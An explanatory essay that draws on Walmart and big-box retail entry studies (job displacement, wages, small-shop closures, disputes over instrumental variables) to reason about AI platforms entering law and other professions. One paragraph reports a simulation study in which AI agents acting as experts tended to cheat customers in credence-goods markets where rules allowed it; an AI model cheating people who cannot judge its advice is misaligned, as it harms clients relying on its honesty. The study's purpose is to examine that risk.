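# What big-box retail entry studies predict about AI platforms entering professional services

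## Background: large retailers, AI platforms and the comparison between them

A big-box retailer is a chain that sells a wide range of goods at low prices from very large stores. Walmart is the largest, and since the late 1980s economists have studied how its stores affect jobs, pay, small firms and prices in the places where they open. Similar questions now arise about AI platforms, which are companies, such as OpenAI, that supply a general AI model and products built on it to many firms or people. Some of those products do work that lawyers, doctors and designers sell. A store opening in a county and an AI service starting to sell in a profession are both examples of entry, the arrival of a new seller in a market. Whether the retail findings can help predict what AI platforms will do depends on what caused the retail effects and whether the same causes operate in professional services.

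### Walmart's expansion

Sam Walton opened the first Walmart in Rogers, Arkansas, in 1962. *The effects of Wal-Mart on local labor markets* (Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella, 2008) describes how Walmart filled one territory with stores, each within a day's drive of a warehouse, before moving on to the next, so it did not reach California until 1990 or Vermont until 1995. In 1988 the company opened its first Supercenter, in Washington, Missouri. Supercenters, the company's largest stores, added a full grocery to the clothes, toys and housewares of the older ones.

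Supercenters accounted for most of the growth that followed. *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power* (Wiltshire, 2023) reports that Walmart added over one million US jobs between 1990 and 2005, half of all US retail job growth in that period. Its share of the country's retail workers rose from 2.5 to 8.8 percent. By the end of 2005 it had opened over 1,900 Supercenters, and a typical one employed more than 350 people. For the average county getting its first Supercenter, that equaled 20 percent of existing retail jobs. There were almost 3,500 Supercenters in 2019, according to INET Oxford, an economics research institute.

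Walmart's share of retail job growth, about half, counts everyone it hired, including some who would otherwise have worked for shops whose customers left. It therefore doesn't measure how many retail jobs exist because of Walmart. Displacement is the sales or jobs that existing firms lose because customers move to the entrant. The net employment effect is the number of jobs the entrant adds minus the jobs lost elsewhere, compared with what would have happened without entry. If a store hires 350 people and its competitors cut 300 jobs, the net effect is 50.

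*The Causes and Consequences of Wal-Mart's Growth* (Basker, 2007) attributes Walmart's low prices first to technology and then to scale. The company installed a computer in its first distribution center in 1969 and had connected all its stores and warehouses to one network by the late 1970s. Better technology let the chain grow, and growth lowered its costs further. By one estimate that Basker reports, a 10 percent rise in total sales cut the cost of an additional sale by 2 percent. AI platforms have a somewhat similar cost structure, because training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

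### Professional services and shop work

There is no agreed list of professional services. Von Nordenflycht, in *What Is a Professional Service Firm?* (2010), reviewed 30 works that gave examples and found law in 26 of them, medical practices in five and graphic design in one. He identified three characteristics of professional service firms, which a firm can have to a greater or lesser degree. The work depends on complex knowledge held by individual workers, it needs little capital, and the workforce belongs to a profession that controls its own training, licensing and discipline. Law firms have all three, whereas hospitals need a lot of equipment and designers are skilled but not licensed.

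Licensing is much more common in law and healthcare than in sales or creative work. In 2025, 59.8 percent of Americans in legal occupations held a license, as did 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 14.7 percent in sales occupations, which include real estate and insurance agents as well as shop staff, and 9.8 percent in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. On this measure, creative work is closer to retail than to law or healthcare, and an entrant faces few legal barriers there.

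Professional services are also harder for buyers to judge than groceries. A shopper can compare a can of peas at Walmart with the same can at another store, but someone who pays for legal or medical advice often cannot tell whether it was any good, even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods, which *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines as goods where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended treatment. A real patient who took that advice would have had healthy teeth afterwards, and so no sign that the treatment was unnecessary.

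This matters for the comparison because Walmart competed on price, and a low price is easy to interpret when the goods are identical. A low price for advice may mean good advice sold cheaply, or bad advice. An AI seller may not solve this problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports simulations of credence goods markets in which AI agents played both the experts and the customers. The expert agents tended to cheat where the rules allowed it, unless the researchers gave them a concern for others. The customer agents focused on how low prices were and paid little attention to the sellers' incentives. This is weak evidence about real clients and patients, because no humans took part and OpenAI has since replaced the model, GPT-5.1, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI expert is honest by default.

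### Three routes into a profession

An AI platform can sell tools to the firms that already do the work, making those firms its customers. OpenAI does this with Astra for Legal, which it opened to all its ChatGPT Enterprise customers on November 18, 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tried to Hire an AI-Native Law Firm's Team*. The closest retail parallel is a company that sells bar-code scanners to every shop in town, rather than a new Walmart across the road. Law firms may still cut jobs, but without any client having to change firms.

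A platform can also serve the public directly. For example, a tenant with an eviction notice might ask a chatbot what to do and never call a lawyer. In that case, according to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), the model "itself becomes an expert" whose expertise the consumer cannot adequately evaluate. Of the three routes, this one looks most like a store opening. One large difference is that a Supercenter hires 350 people in the county while a chatbot hires nobody there, so almost nothing offsets whatever jobs local firms lose.

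Finally, a platform can own a practice and take on clients itself. So far the clearest examples are start-ups that use AI, rather than companies that supply general models. Rose (2026), in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*, describes one that worked with over 150 clients in its first six months. Faisal, citing the trade publication *Artificial Lawyer*, writes that OpenAI held talks about hiring key staff from another such firm, in the United States, but the firm turned it down.

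One company can follow several routes at once. A platform that sells tools to law firms and also answers the public's legal questions both supplies those firms and competes with them.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Measuring the effect of entry requires comparing what happened to a place or occupation with what would have happened without the entrant, which nobody can observe. The same place before the store opened is a bad substitute because Walmart chose where to go, reportedly looking for small towns with growing populations.

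Take an invented town with 1,000 retail jobs, growing fast enough to have 1,100 in five years. A chain notices the growth and opens a store. The store hires, rival shops shrink, and the net effect is a loss of 30 jobs, so after five years the town has 1,070. Anyone who compares before with after sees a gain of 70 jobs and credits the store with it. The true effect was a loss of 30, so even the sign is wrong. (The error can also run the other way. Wiltshire points out that Walmart might have favored depressed counties, where low prices appeal most, and then its stores would look worse than they were.)

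Economists have three main ways to handle this problem. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in affected places with the change in unaffected ones. Suppose a similar town without a store went from 1,000 retail jobs to 1,100. The researcher subtracts that gain of 100 from the first town's gain of 70 and gets the right answer, a loss of 30 jobs. But the result depends on which town is used for comparison. If the second town had gained only 20 jobs, the estimate would have been a gain of 50.

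Another problem arises when stores open in different years. Researchers who aren't careful end up comparing towns that have new stores with towns that have older ones. If the older stores are still reducing employment, the estimated effect of the new stores can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. *Monopsony power and poverty*, a study of Supercenter openings and household incomes, uses a "stacked" form of the method, which economists developed to avoid such comparisons.

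Often no single town is a good match, so researchers can use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places built to match the affected place before entry. If one storeless town is on course to add 60 jobs and another 140, an equal mix of the two adds 100, and the researcher again finds a loss of 30. A close match in the years before the opening suggests, but does not guarantee, that the mix and the affected place would have stayed close had the store not opened. Wiltshire strengthens the method by building his mix only from counties where Walmart tried to open a Supercenter and local opposition stopped it, so Walmart had picked every county in the comparison. Counties that kept Walmart out may still differ from those that did not. INET Oxford reports evidence that more heavily unionized areas were less likely to get a Supercenter, which supports this concern.

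An instrumental variable is something that affects where or when entry happens and affects the outcome only through entry. Distance from a chain's first warehouse might be one. In a hypothetical example, towns near the warehouse and towns far from it would each have gained 50 retail jobs on average without any stores. Because of distance, 80 percent of the near towns get a store, but only 20 percent of the far towns do. If each store reduces that gain by 30 jobs, the near towns gain 26 jobs on average and the far towns gain 44. Dividing the 18-job difference by the difference in the share of towns with stores, 0.6, gives 30 jobs lost per store. The researcher compares all the near towns with all the far ones, which avoids comparing towns the chain chose with towns it passed over.

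The hard part is finding a variable that has no other effect on jobs. In the two best-known attempts for Walmart, Basker used the dates on which Walmart planned to open its stores, and Neumark and colleagues used distance from its Arkansas headquarters, combined with time. Neumark and colleagues object that the plans reflect the same hopes of local growth as the openings themselves. Basker replies that counties near the headquarters resemble one another in population density and industry, so distance could affect jobs directly. Both objections are reasonable, and Basker concedes that the problem has "no ironclad solution". The choice of method matters because the two sides also disagree about whether a Walmart adds or removes retail jobs.

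ChatGPT became available across the United States at once, so researchers can't compare towns that have it with towns that don't. Instead, they tend to compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or speed up. They usually use difference-in-differences, with occupations in place of towns. This has the same weakness as comparing towns, because exposed and unexposed occupations might have diverged even without AI.

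### The argument from retail to the professions

The argument runs as follows.

1. Large low-cost entrants had certain effects on jobs, pay, rival firms and prices in retail.
2. Those effects came through identifiable channels.
3. AI platforms meet the conditions for some of these channels in some professions.
4. So, in those professions, similar effects are likely.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Without it, the comparison is only that Walmart and OpenAI are both large and charge low prices, which is a weak basis for prediction. The second premise is also harder to establish than the first, because retail studies typically measure an outcome, such as the number of jobs in a county, and researchers have to infer how the store caused it. Four causal channels recur in the literature.

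The most obvious way a large retailer's entry can hurt existing stores is by taking their sales. Basker cites a study of a supermarket in upstate New York that lost 17 percent of its sales volume in the year after a Supercenter opened two miles away, though it stayed in business. Sales can shift this way only if customers can switch. In law and medicine, licensing rules may prevent that, at least for work that only a licensed person may perform.

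Lower prices can enlarge a market as well as shift sales between sellers. The size of the increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent price cut raises the quantity by about 5 percent, and total spending falls. With an elasticity of 2, the quantity rises by about 20 percent, and total spending rises. People do not eat twice as much because groceries are cheap, but they might well buy more legal advice if it were cheaper, since many now go without it, though this is a conjecture until someone measures it.

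Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay workers less than their output is worth because they have few other offers. Low-paid retail workers have few alternatives because they cannot afford to travel far for a job. Wiltshire notes that highly skilled workers are often more able to go elsewhere. An AI platform also employs very few lawyers or doctors, so it could gain similar power over their incomes only in some other way, for instance if they came to depend on it for clients.

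The last channel is the loss of purchases from local suppliers. An independent grocer might buy from a nearby wholesaler, bakery or dairy, whereas Walmart buys centrally. Everyone accepts that local wholesalers lost business, but the effect on manufacturers is disputed. Basker thought a single store was very unlikely to affect local factory jobs, so she used them to check her method. She found no significant effect. Wiltshire studied the larger Supercenters with a different method and found that local goods producers suffered especially large losses.

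A law firm buys little from factories and mainly pays for people's time, so the counterpart in a profession would be money that once went to junior lawyers, paralegals or freelance illustrators and now goes to a platform as a subscription. This can happen even when the platform only sells tools, because a firm that buys them may keep all its clients and still spend less on local staff.

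## Walmart store openings and the count of retail jobs

The two best-known studies of Walmart's effect on retail jobs reached opposite conclusions. Basker (2005), in *Job Creation or Destruction?*, found that a county gained 100 retail jobs in the year a store opened, but only 50 remained five years later, as other shops closed or shrank. The county also lost about 20 wholesale jobs. Neumark and colleagues found that an opening cost the county about 150 retail jobs, or 2.7 percent, and lowered total retail earnings by about 1.5 percent. They estimated that each Walmart worker replaced about 1.4 other retail workers.

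Both studies used job counts from the Census Bureau's annual County Business Patterns, starting in 1977. They differ mainly in their instrumental variables, and this choice greatly affects the estimates. When Neumark and colleagues compared counties and years with and without openings, they found a gain of about 40 retail jobs per store. When they applied their instrument to the same data, they found a loss of 146 jobs per store.

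### Planned opening dates

Walmart numbers its stores when it plans them. Basker treated the numbers as the order in which Walmart planned to open the stores, and used the company's annual reports to work out the year each store was due to open. She then used the planned openings to predict actual openings in each county and year, and estimated how retail jobs responded to the predicted openings.

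The planned opening date is used because it doesn't change if Walmart later reschedules a store in response to the local economy. Suppose Walmart plans a store for 1985, the local economy weakens, and the company delays the opening until spending recovers in 1987. Retail jobs rise that year partly because of the recovery, but a comparison based on the actual opening date would attribute the whole rise to the store.

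Planned opening dates also helped correct for errors in the actual dates, which Basker collected from directories, atlases and company reports. She left out very small and long-declining counties because Walmart rarely enters them, and she allowed employment patterns to differ between urban, suburban and rural counties.

Basker later acknowledged that the method works only if Walmart cannot forecast a county's economy one or two years ahead, and that it addresses only the timing of a store, not its location, because a county that never got a store has no planned opening date.

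### Distance from Arkansas, year by year

Neumark and colleagues relied on Walmart's gradual spread from its first store, in Benton County, Arkansas. They drew rings around the county, most of them 100 miles wide, and followed openings in each ring up to 1995. Most openings came earlier in the near rings than in the far ones. This pattern ended after 1995, since Walmart had reached the farthest parts of the country and was only filling gaps.

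Walmart expanded from town to town partly for reasons that had little to do with any one county's prospects. Sam Walton wrote in his autobiography that opening in neighboring towns kept stores close to warehouses and also saved a great deal on advertising, because customers spread the news themselves.

The instrument is the combination of ring and year, because counties near Arkansas differ from distant ones in too many lasting ways for distance alone to work. Suppose stores are opening only in a ring 150 miles out around 1980, and only in a ring 1,100 miles out around 1993. If retail jobs grow unusually slowly in the near ring around 1980 and in the far ring around 1993, the arrival of the stores can explain the pattern. A permanent difference between the two regions can't, because it would not slow growth in one ring in the first period and in the other ring in the second.

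The last step was to estimate whether a county's retail jobs grew more slowly in years when many stores opened in its ring, regardless of whether the county itself got one. The estimate therefore does not depend on which towns Walmart chose within a ring.

The instruments, 272 combinations of ring and year, predicted openings only weakly in the preferred version. Weak instruments pull the estimate towards the simple comparison, which showed a gain in jobs, so this problem would understate the loss. Ordinary sampling error is a bigger concern. The estimate of 146 jobs lost has a standard error of 48, which gives a conventional 95 percent range of roughly 50 to 240.

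### How many jobs each Walmart worker replaces

Neumark and colleagues divided the loss of 150 jobs by an average store workforce of 360, a figure they took from Basker. This gives a net loss of 0.42 jobs per Walmart worker, so each Walmart worker replaces 1.42 others, which they rounded to 1.4. Working backward from the rounded ratio gives a store with 375 workers instead of 360.

Net employment rises or falls depending on whether this ratio is above or below one. The table converts each study's result into the number of jobs lost at other retailers when a Walmart with 360 workers opens. "Lost" includes jobs that those retailers would have added if the Walmart had not opened.

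| Estimate | Net effect on county retail jobs | Jobs lost at other retailers | Jobs lost per Walmart worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned dates, year of entry | +100 | 260 | 0.72 |
| Planned dates, after five years | +50 | 310 | 0.86 |
| Break-even | 0 | 360 | 1.00 |
| Distance and year | −150 | 510 | 1.42 |

A ratio of 1.1 would mean a net loss of 36 jobs, and a ratio of 0.9 would mean a net gain of 36. So a researcher who misjudges rivals' losses by a fifth of the store's staff can report a net gain in jobs when there was a net loss. The exact store size matters less. If the store had 300 workers, which Basker gives as the median for Walmart's smaller discount stores, the long-run ratios would be 0.83 and 1.5.

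A ratio above one is plausible if Walmart needs fewer people to sell the same goods. Neumark and colleagues cite a McKinsey study that found that in 1995 Walmart sold 36 percent more per employee than Kmart and 70 percent more than Sears. If every dollar spent at a new Walmart had come from a Kmart in the same county, and Kmart had cut its staff in proportion, each Walmart worker would have replaced 1.36 Kmart workers. A ratio below one needs another explanation, such as shoppers driving in from other counties, rivals keeping staff on despite lower sales, or low prices leading people to buy more.

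### The dispute over the instruments

More than one group of researchers has objected that Walmart's plans reflect the same hopes of local growth as its openings. Dube, Eidlin and Lester (2005), in *Impact of Wal-Mart Growth on Earnings throughout the Retail Sector*, thought that most of the bias might enter at the planning stage, with later changes to the schedule mattering less. Neumark and colleagues add that using the instrument could then produce more bias than using no instrument. They also point out that a plan can affect rivals before any store opens. After Walmart announced 40 Supercenters for California in 2003, supermarket chains there sought to cut labor costs, and four months of conflict with their workers followed, all before the first Supercenter opened.

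Some direct evidence suggests that Walmart tended to open stores in counties where retail employment was already growing faster. In states where it was expanding between 1983 and 1985, a county whose retail employment had grown one percentage point faster per year was 2.7 percent more likely to get a store. The difference is small, and the estimates for 1988–1990 and 1993–1995 were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Past growth is also only a rough measure of the growth Walmart expected.

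This objection therefore gives a reason to think that Basker's estimate of 50 jobs gained is too high, but it doesn't show by how much. For the true effect to be a loss of 150 jobs, her estimate would have to be off by 200 jobs per store, more than half of the store's own staff. Her instrument gives an answer close to that of a simple comparison, which suggests that either the timing of openings caused little bias or using planned dates does little to remove it.

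Basker notes that almost all the big American population centers lie between 900 and 1,300 miles from Walmart's headquarters. If a recession hit that band especially hard in the early 1990s, just as the stores were arriving, the distance-based method would attribute to Walmart job losses that the recession caused. Neumark and colleagues respond that places at the same distance from Arkansas lie in every direction, so they have little reason to rise and fall together. They also adjusted for total payroll in each county, which should account for part of any local slump.

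In *When Good Instruments Go Bad*, Basker (2007) tested the method using a 2005 draft that estimated a loss of about 200 jobs per store. When she applied it to factory jobs, it implied that Walmart had a large effect on those too, although a single store buys little from local factories. She also found that retail jobs varied with distance and year in the same way in counties with and without a Walmart.

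The published article partly addressed the result for factories. Neumark and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on manufacturing once they allowed each county its own trend. But their estimate was a loss of 60 jobs with a standard error of 73, so the 95 percent range runs from about 200 jobs lost to 80 gained. That range doesn't rule out a false effect as large as the retail one. Without the separate trends, the method showed a gain of 161 factory jobs, which Neumark and colleagues took as a sign that it was picking up regional trends. The retail estimate changed less when they added the trends, from a loss of 167 jobs to a loss of 146.

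The result for counties without a Walmart is more damaging. If distance and year affect retail jobs only through store openings, they should have little effect where no store opened. Some effect is possible because residents may shop in the next county, but that makes it hard to explain an effect as large as the one in counties with stores. The published article doesn't address this directly. Its nearest test drops every county that never had a store, which reduces the loss to 103 jobs but does not show what happened in the dropped counties. The article's other checks also found losses, including one that excluded all counties within 300 miles of Benton County. But most of these checks rely on the same basic assumption, so they can't test whether it is sound.

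The estimated loss also shrank, from about 200 jobs in the 2005 draft to 180 in Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella (2006) and 150 in the final version. The ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.4 between the last two. The drop of about 50 jobs is roughly as large as Basker's entire long-run gain. Her criticism casts real doubt on the loss of 150 jobs, but it doesn't establish a gain, which depends on planned dates being a good instrument. In 2022, Wiltshire wrote that researchers still disagreed about how to identify Walmart's effect, and turned instead to counties that had blocked a store.

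### Total retail earnings

A county's total retail earnings depend on both the number of jobs and what they pay, so earnings offer another way to look at the same question. In *A Downward Push*, Dube, Lester and Eidlin (2007) studied 1992 to 2000, when Walmart grew from 1,800 American stores to 2,500 and opened three-quarters of its new stores in metropolitan counties. They used the government's quarterly census of employment and wages, and they too predicted openings from each county's distance from Benton County and the year.

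Each new store lowered average retail earnings in its county by 0.5 to 0.9 percent and total retail earnings by about 1.5 percent. Average pay fell by about 1 percent in general merchandise, the category that includes Walmart, and by 1.5 percent in grocery stores. The effect appeared only in metropolitan counties, where pay was already higher and more workers belonged to unions. *Firm Entry and Wages*, a fuller version of the research, attributes only a small part of the fall to a change in workers' skills.

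If total earnings fell by 1.5 percent and average earnings by 0.5 to 0.9 percent, the number of jobs must have fallen by roughly 0.6 to 1 percent, so Dube and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Walmart had added jobs. Neumark and colleagues also found a 1.5 percent fall in total earnings, but with 2.7 percent fewer jobs. Those figures imply that average earnings rose by about 1.2 percent, though the researchers found no clear change when they estimated earnings per worker directly. Their result for total earnings is also less secure than their result for jobs, because it isn't statistically significant in the version with separate county trends.

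The two estimates of 1.5 percent do not independently confirm each other, because both teams used distance from Arkansas. Neumark and colleagues also objected that the Berkeley team's study period runs past 1995, by which time Walmart's outward spread had ended. The Berkeley team's estimate is supported by its finding that restaurant workers' pay did not change, since a general decline in low-wage pay at certain distances from Arkansas would probably have affected restaurants too.

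Dube and colleagues estimated the national loss in retail wages in 2000 at $4.5 billion. They multiplied a 1 percent loss per store in metropolitan counties by an average of 1.5 stores per county and a metropolitan retail wage bill of $300 billion. They also estimated that 50 stores lower a state's average retail wage by 10 percent. Both estimates are based on the assumption that a second store has as much effect as the first.

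### A loss within a growing industry

None of these estimates means that retail employment fell, only that it grew less than it would have without Walmart. Between 1961, the year before the first Walmart opened, and 2004, the number of American retail jobs rose from 5.56 million to 15.06 million. Neumark and colleagues worked out what their result would imply for that total. If each of 3,066 stores removed 146 jobs, Walmart removed about 450,000 altogether, and without it there would have been 15.51 million retail jobs in 2004, or 3 percent more. Retail employment multiplied by 2.71 over the period instead of 2.79. (The article presents these as growth of 271 and 279 percent, but they are ratios of the final level to the first. The actual rise was 171 percent.)

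The 2.7 percent loss is for a county of average size, with 5,659 retail jobs. The median county had only 1,105, so losing the same number of jobs there would be a far larger share. For the less populous half of counties, Neumark and colleagues estimated a loss of 90 jobs per store, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### Displacement within retail

The studies disagree about the net effect, but both imply that Walmart displaced many jobs at other retailers. Even on Basker's long-run estimate, other retailers lost about 310 jobs for the 360 that Walmart added. Dube and colleagues explain that a factory selling to the rest of the country can add jobs without taking any from its neighbors, whereas a store mostly sells to people who were already buying similar things nearby.

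Walmart's closest rivals seem to have lost the most jobs. In counties with detailed figures, Neumark and colleagues found that an opening added only about 18 general merchandise jobs, a category in which the Census Bureau includes Walmart's own staff. Since the new store employed 360 people, other general merchandise shops must have lost about 340 jobs. Retail as a whole lost 106 jobs in the same counties, so grocers, clothes shops and other retailers together lost about 120. These are rough numbers from an incomplete set of counties, but they fit Basker's finding of no effect on kinds of retail that Walmart doesn't compete with. *Wal-Mart and the Geography of Grocery Retailing*, which covers 1994 to 2006, found that the damage to supermarkets fell within two miles of the new store, mostly on businesses already in decline, which tended to shrink rather than close.

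Walmart's own hiring brings the net change in retail jobs close to zero despite these losses at rival sellers. Because AI platforms create no local jobs, the losses are a better guide to their effects than the net figure.

The job counts leave several things out. They count part-time and full-time jobs equally, so if Walmart relied more on part-time staff than the shops it displaced, total hours worked could have fallen despite a gain of 50 jobs. They exclude the self-employed, so closing a one-person shop doesn't count as a job loss. And they cover only the county where the store opened, although Basker says that some of the gain may have come from neighboring counties and that attempts to measure this had failed.

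The studies also do not show what happened to the people who lost work. Neumark and colleagues suspected that total employment was unaffected in the longer run because workers moved to other industries. Basker could not measure the effect on total employment precisely, because a change of 50 jobs is less than 1 percent of employment in a typical county.

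## Small shops and new businesses after a Walmart opens

County job counts leave out the self-employed, so they miss much of what happens to the smallest shops when a Walmart opens. The new store may force existing shops to close, and it may change how many new businesses start or how much their owners earn. These outcomes can change in different ways. If five hardware stores close and five cafés open, the number of small businesses stays the same, even though five owners have lost their shops. Much of the disagreement about Walmart and small business comes from comparing studies that measured different outcomes.

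### How chains and small shops choose counties

Jia (2007), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, studied discount retailing in 2,065 counties with 5,000 to 64,000 people. The average county had 4.75 small discount shops (general merchandise shops with fewer than 20 workers) in 1978, 3.79 in 1988 and 3.46 in 1997. The share of these counties with a Walmart rose from 32 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1997.

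To estimate how much of the later decline Walmart caused, Jia built a model with three stages. In the first, small shops open wherever they expect to recover their start-up costs, without foreseeing the chains. Walmart and Kmart, the other big national discounter of the time, then each choose which counties to enter, knowing that small shops will react. Finally, existing small shops stay open if they are still profitable, and new ones open if they can also cover their start-up costs.

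In the model, a chain's profit in a county has these parts:

profit = market size − competition from the other chain − competition from small shops + δ × (sum of 1/distance to the chain's other stores within about 50 miles) + factors the researcher cannot see

The number δ measures how much a chain gains from having stores near one another, which can share deliveries, advertising and knowledge of the area. A store 10 miles away helps three times as much as one 30 miles away. Jia estimated that without this gain Walmart would have entered 15.6 percent fewer counties in 1988 and 7.1 percent fewer in 1997.

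Because a chain's nearby stores make each other more profitable, the chain can't decide on each county separately. Suppose a new store would lose $50,000 a year by itself, but it and the chain's existing store in the next county would each earn $30,000 more by being close together. The new store would still lose $20,000, but the chain would gain $10,000 overall, so it would open the store.

With 2,065 counties, the number of possible sets of store locations has more than 600 digits. Jia narrowed them down by starting with a store in every county, removing those not worth having even with all the others open, and repeating until nothing changed. This gives the largest set the chain could want. Starting with no stores and adding the worthwhile ones gives the smallest, and only the sets between these two need checking.

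Walmart's stores in neighboring counties also help separate cause from effect, much as an instrumental variable does. Walmart is more likely to enter a county if it already has stores next door, but those stores should affect the county's small shops only by bringing a Walmart there. This assumption fails if people drive to the next county to shop. Jia thought this effect was small, because few people travel more than 10 or 15 miles for such goods and the typical Walmart in her counties was 21 miles from the nearest other one. The assumption also fails if neighboring counties share good or bad conditions missing from the data, which Jia accepted as a limitation.

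### Walmart's share of the decline

Between 1988 and 1997 these counties lost a net 693 small discount shops. When Jia held everything but Walmart's expansion at 1988 conditions, her model predicted a loss of 380 shops, or 55 percent of the actual decline. When she started from 1997 conditions and reversed Walmart's expansion, the difference was 259 shops, or 37 percent. Her abstract gives the range as 40 to 50 percent.

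These are shares of the net decline, so they don't mean that Walmart caused about half of all closures. Some of the 380 missing shops may have closed, and others may never have opened.

In the model, a new Walmart in 1988 caused about 1.1 of a county's other discount stores to close. Including those, 2.9 stores either closed or could no longer earn back what they had cost to open. Counting shops would miss the harm to the second group, which stayed open because closing wouldn't recover the start-up money. Kmart did about as much damage as Walmart.

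Jia's results cover only general merchandise, and she thought Walmart's full effect on local shops could be much larger. She tried adding shops that sell building materials and home furnishings, but the model fitted them poorly. Her data also count shops rather than companies, and she assumed that every small shop was an independent business, so a small branch of a chain counts as one.

### Distance and line of business

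A county is too large to show which shops suffer most. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Krizan (2009), in *Mom-and-Pop Meet Big-Box*, used Census Bureau records to locate shops around Washington, D.C., from 1976 to 2005. They measured each shop's distance from about 1,200 big-box stores from various chains and recorded whether the shop and the big-box store were in the same narrow line of business, as a hardware shop and a home improvement store might be.

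In the year after the first big-box store in their line of business opened within a mile, independent shops' job growth was 27 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Growth was measured as the change in jobs divided by the average of the two years, so 27 points is roughly a quarter of the jobs. Closures accounted for the whole effect. They normally eliminate about 9 percent of jobs at independent shops in a year, and the new store added 31 points to that. The effect was smaller between one and five miles away. Beyond five miles, closures rose only a little, and the effect on job growth was not statistically significant.

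Small chains (defined as those operating in fewer than 15 states) within a mile did even worse, with job growth 34 points lower. Shops in other lines of business mostly showed little change, and the main exceptions were among small chains. Their restaurants grew faster when a big-box store opened nearby, probably because shoppers wanted somewhere to eat, while their other shops in these lines lost some jobs if the new store sold general merchandise.

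These estimates are reliable only if the researchers accounted for whatever attracts big-box stores to a neighborhood. They adjusted for factors including income, education, population growth and highway access. If they missed something that helps all shops, such as a coming housing development, the true damage would be larger than they found. Independent shops in other lines of business generally did not suffer, which suggests that big-box stores had not simply chosen declining neighborhoods.

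The results come from one metropolitan area, which may not represent the country. The effect also varied within that area and was largest in densely populated, low-income neighborhoods. In sparsely populated, high-income neighborhoods, independent shops in the same line of business grew faster after a big-box store expanded nearby, though the researchers treated this result as exploratory.

### Groceries

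Among grocery stores, large chains lost the most. *Wal-Mart and the Geography of Grocery Retailing*, based on 2,072 openings, found that the damage stopped about two miles from a new Supercenter. For each opening, it divided the surrounding area into two-mile-wide rings and compared growth in the inner rings with growth in the outermost, so a boom or slump across the whole area cancels out. The method would understate the damage if Walmart also hurt stores in the outer ring, but moving that ring as far out as 25 miles made little difference.

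In the first four years after a Walmart Supercenter opened, employment growth at other supermarkets within two miles was 5 to 7 percentage points lower. About three-quarters of the effect came from stores that cut staff or hired fewer people, and a quarter from closures. The typical site had 2.9 other supermarkets within two miles, and an opening reduced that number by about 0.15, or roughly one store for every seven Supercenters. Because each opening also added a Walmart, the total number of places to buy groceries rose.

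The losses fell almost entirely on chains with at least 25 stores. Walmart's entry had no measurable effect on supermarkets owned by smaller firms, even in low-income areas, where the large chains suffered most. This is probably because the large chains already sold the same goods as Walmart, in similarly large stores, to people who drove there. Smaller grocers relied more on customers who lived close by or wanted something different. New stores from Kroger, a conventional supermarket chain, had an effect similar in size to Walmart's, though the estimate was less precise. New stores from Save-A-Lot, a discount chain aimed at low-income shoppers, had no measurable effect.

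The data include only stores with sales of at least $2 million a year, so they can't show what happened to the smallest corner shops. But together with the evidence from Washington, they suggest that a shop's similarity to the new store matters more than its size. If the same is true in professional services, a law practice's losses will depend more on how similar its work is to what the AI platform sells than on the size of the practice.

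### New shops that never open

Shops that never open are easy to overlook because there is no closure to record, and the evidence on them is mixed. The rate of new supermarket openings hardly changed, even within two miles of a Supercenter. Around Washington, including new independent shops raised the estimated loss of job growth within a mile of a big-box store from 27 to 32 points, which suggests that the store also discouraged some people from opening a shop in the same line of business.

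*The Wal-Mart effect*, by Paruchuri, Baum and Potere, tracks independent retailers in Florida from 1980, before the state had a Walmart, to 2004. Within Walmart's own zip code, the damage came from fewer shops opening rather than more closing, while in neighboring zip codes it came mainly from closures.

This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Washington, where closures explained the damage to shops closest to the big-box store. The studies covered different stores and areas, and a zip code is a cruder measure of distance than a one-mile circle, but these differences may not explain the disagreement. It seems safest to conclude that a large store can reduce the number of small shops either by causing closures or by reducing openings.

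### The number of small businesses in a state

Local losses need not reduce the total number of small businesses. *Has Wal-Mart Buried Mom and Pop?* (Sobel and Dean, 2008) found that Walmart had no statistically significant long-run effect on the size or profitability of the American small business sector. In a shorter version for *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Dean and Sobel accept that some direct competitors fail but argue that other businesses take their place, a process economists call creative destruction. In Morgantown, West Virginia, where they worked, downtown storefronts emptied after a Walmart opened and then filled again. A women's clothing shop became a restaurant, and an electronics store became an ice cream parlor.

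Their main test compared the 48 contiguous states in 2000. After adjusting for income, age, education and other differences, they found no significant relationship between the number of Walmarts per person and either self-employment or the number of small retail shops. Using the number of Walmarts five years earlier didn't change the result.

Stacy Mitchell of the nonprofit Institute for Local Self-Reliance, who had written the book *Big-Box Swindle*, disputed the study in *Major Flaws Uncovered in Study Claiming Wal-Mart Has Not Harmed Small Business*. She objected that it counted shops rather than companies, so a Starbucks with eight workers counted as a small business. The number of retail companies with fewer than ten workers fell by a fifth between 1982 and 2002. Mitchell also pointed out that some states with few Walmarts, such as California, have many Target and other big-box stores,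 so comparing states by their Walmarts alone could hide the effect of big-box stores in general.

The objection about companies is right, and it matters for any claim about independent owners. But Mitchell's own figures do not show what Walmart caused, as Mitchell acknowledges. Independent shops were declining for other reasons too. Haltiwanger and colleagues note that retail had been shifting from single stores to chains for decades, with single stores' share of retail jobs falling from 53 percent in 1976 to 39 percent in 2000.

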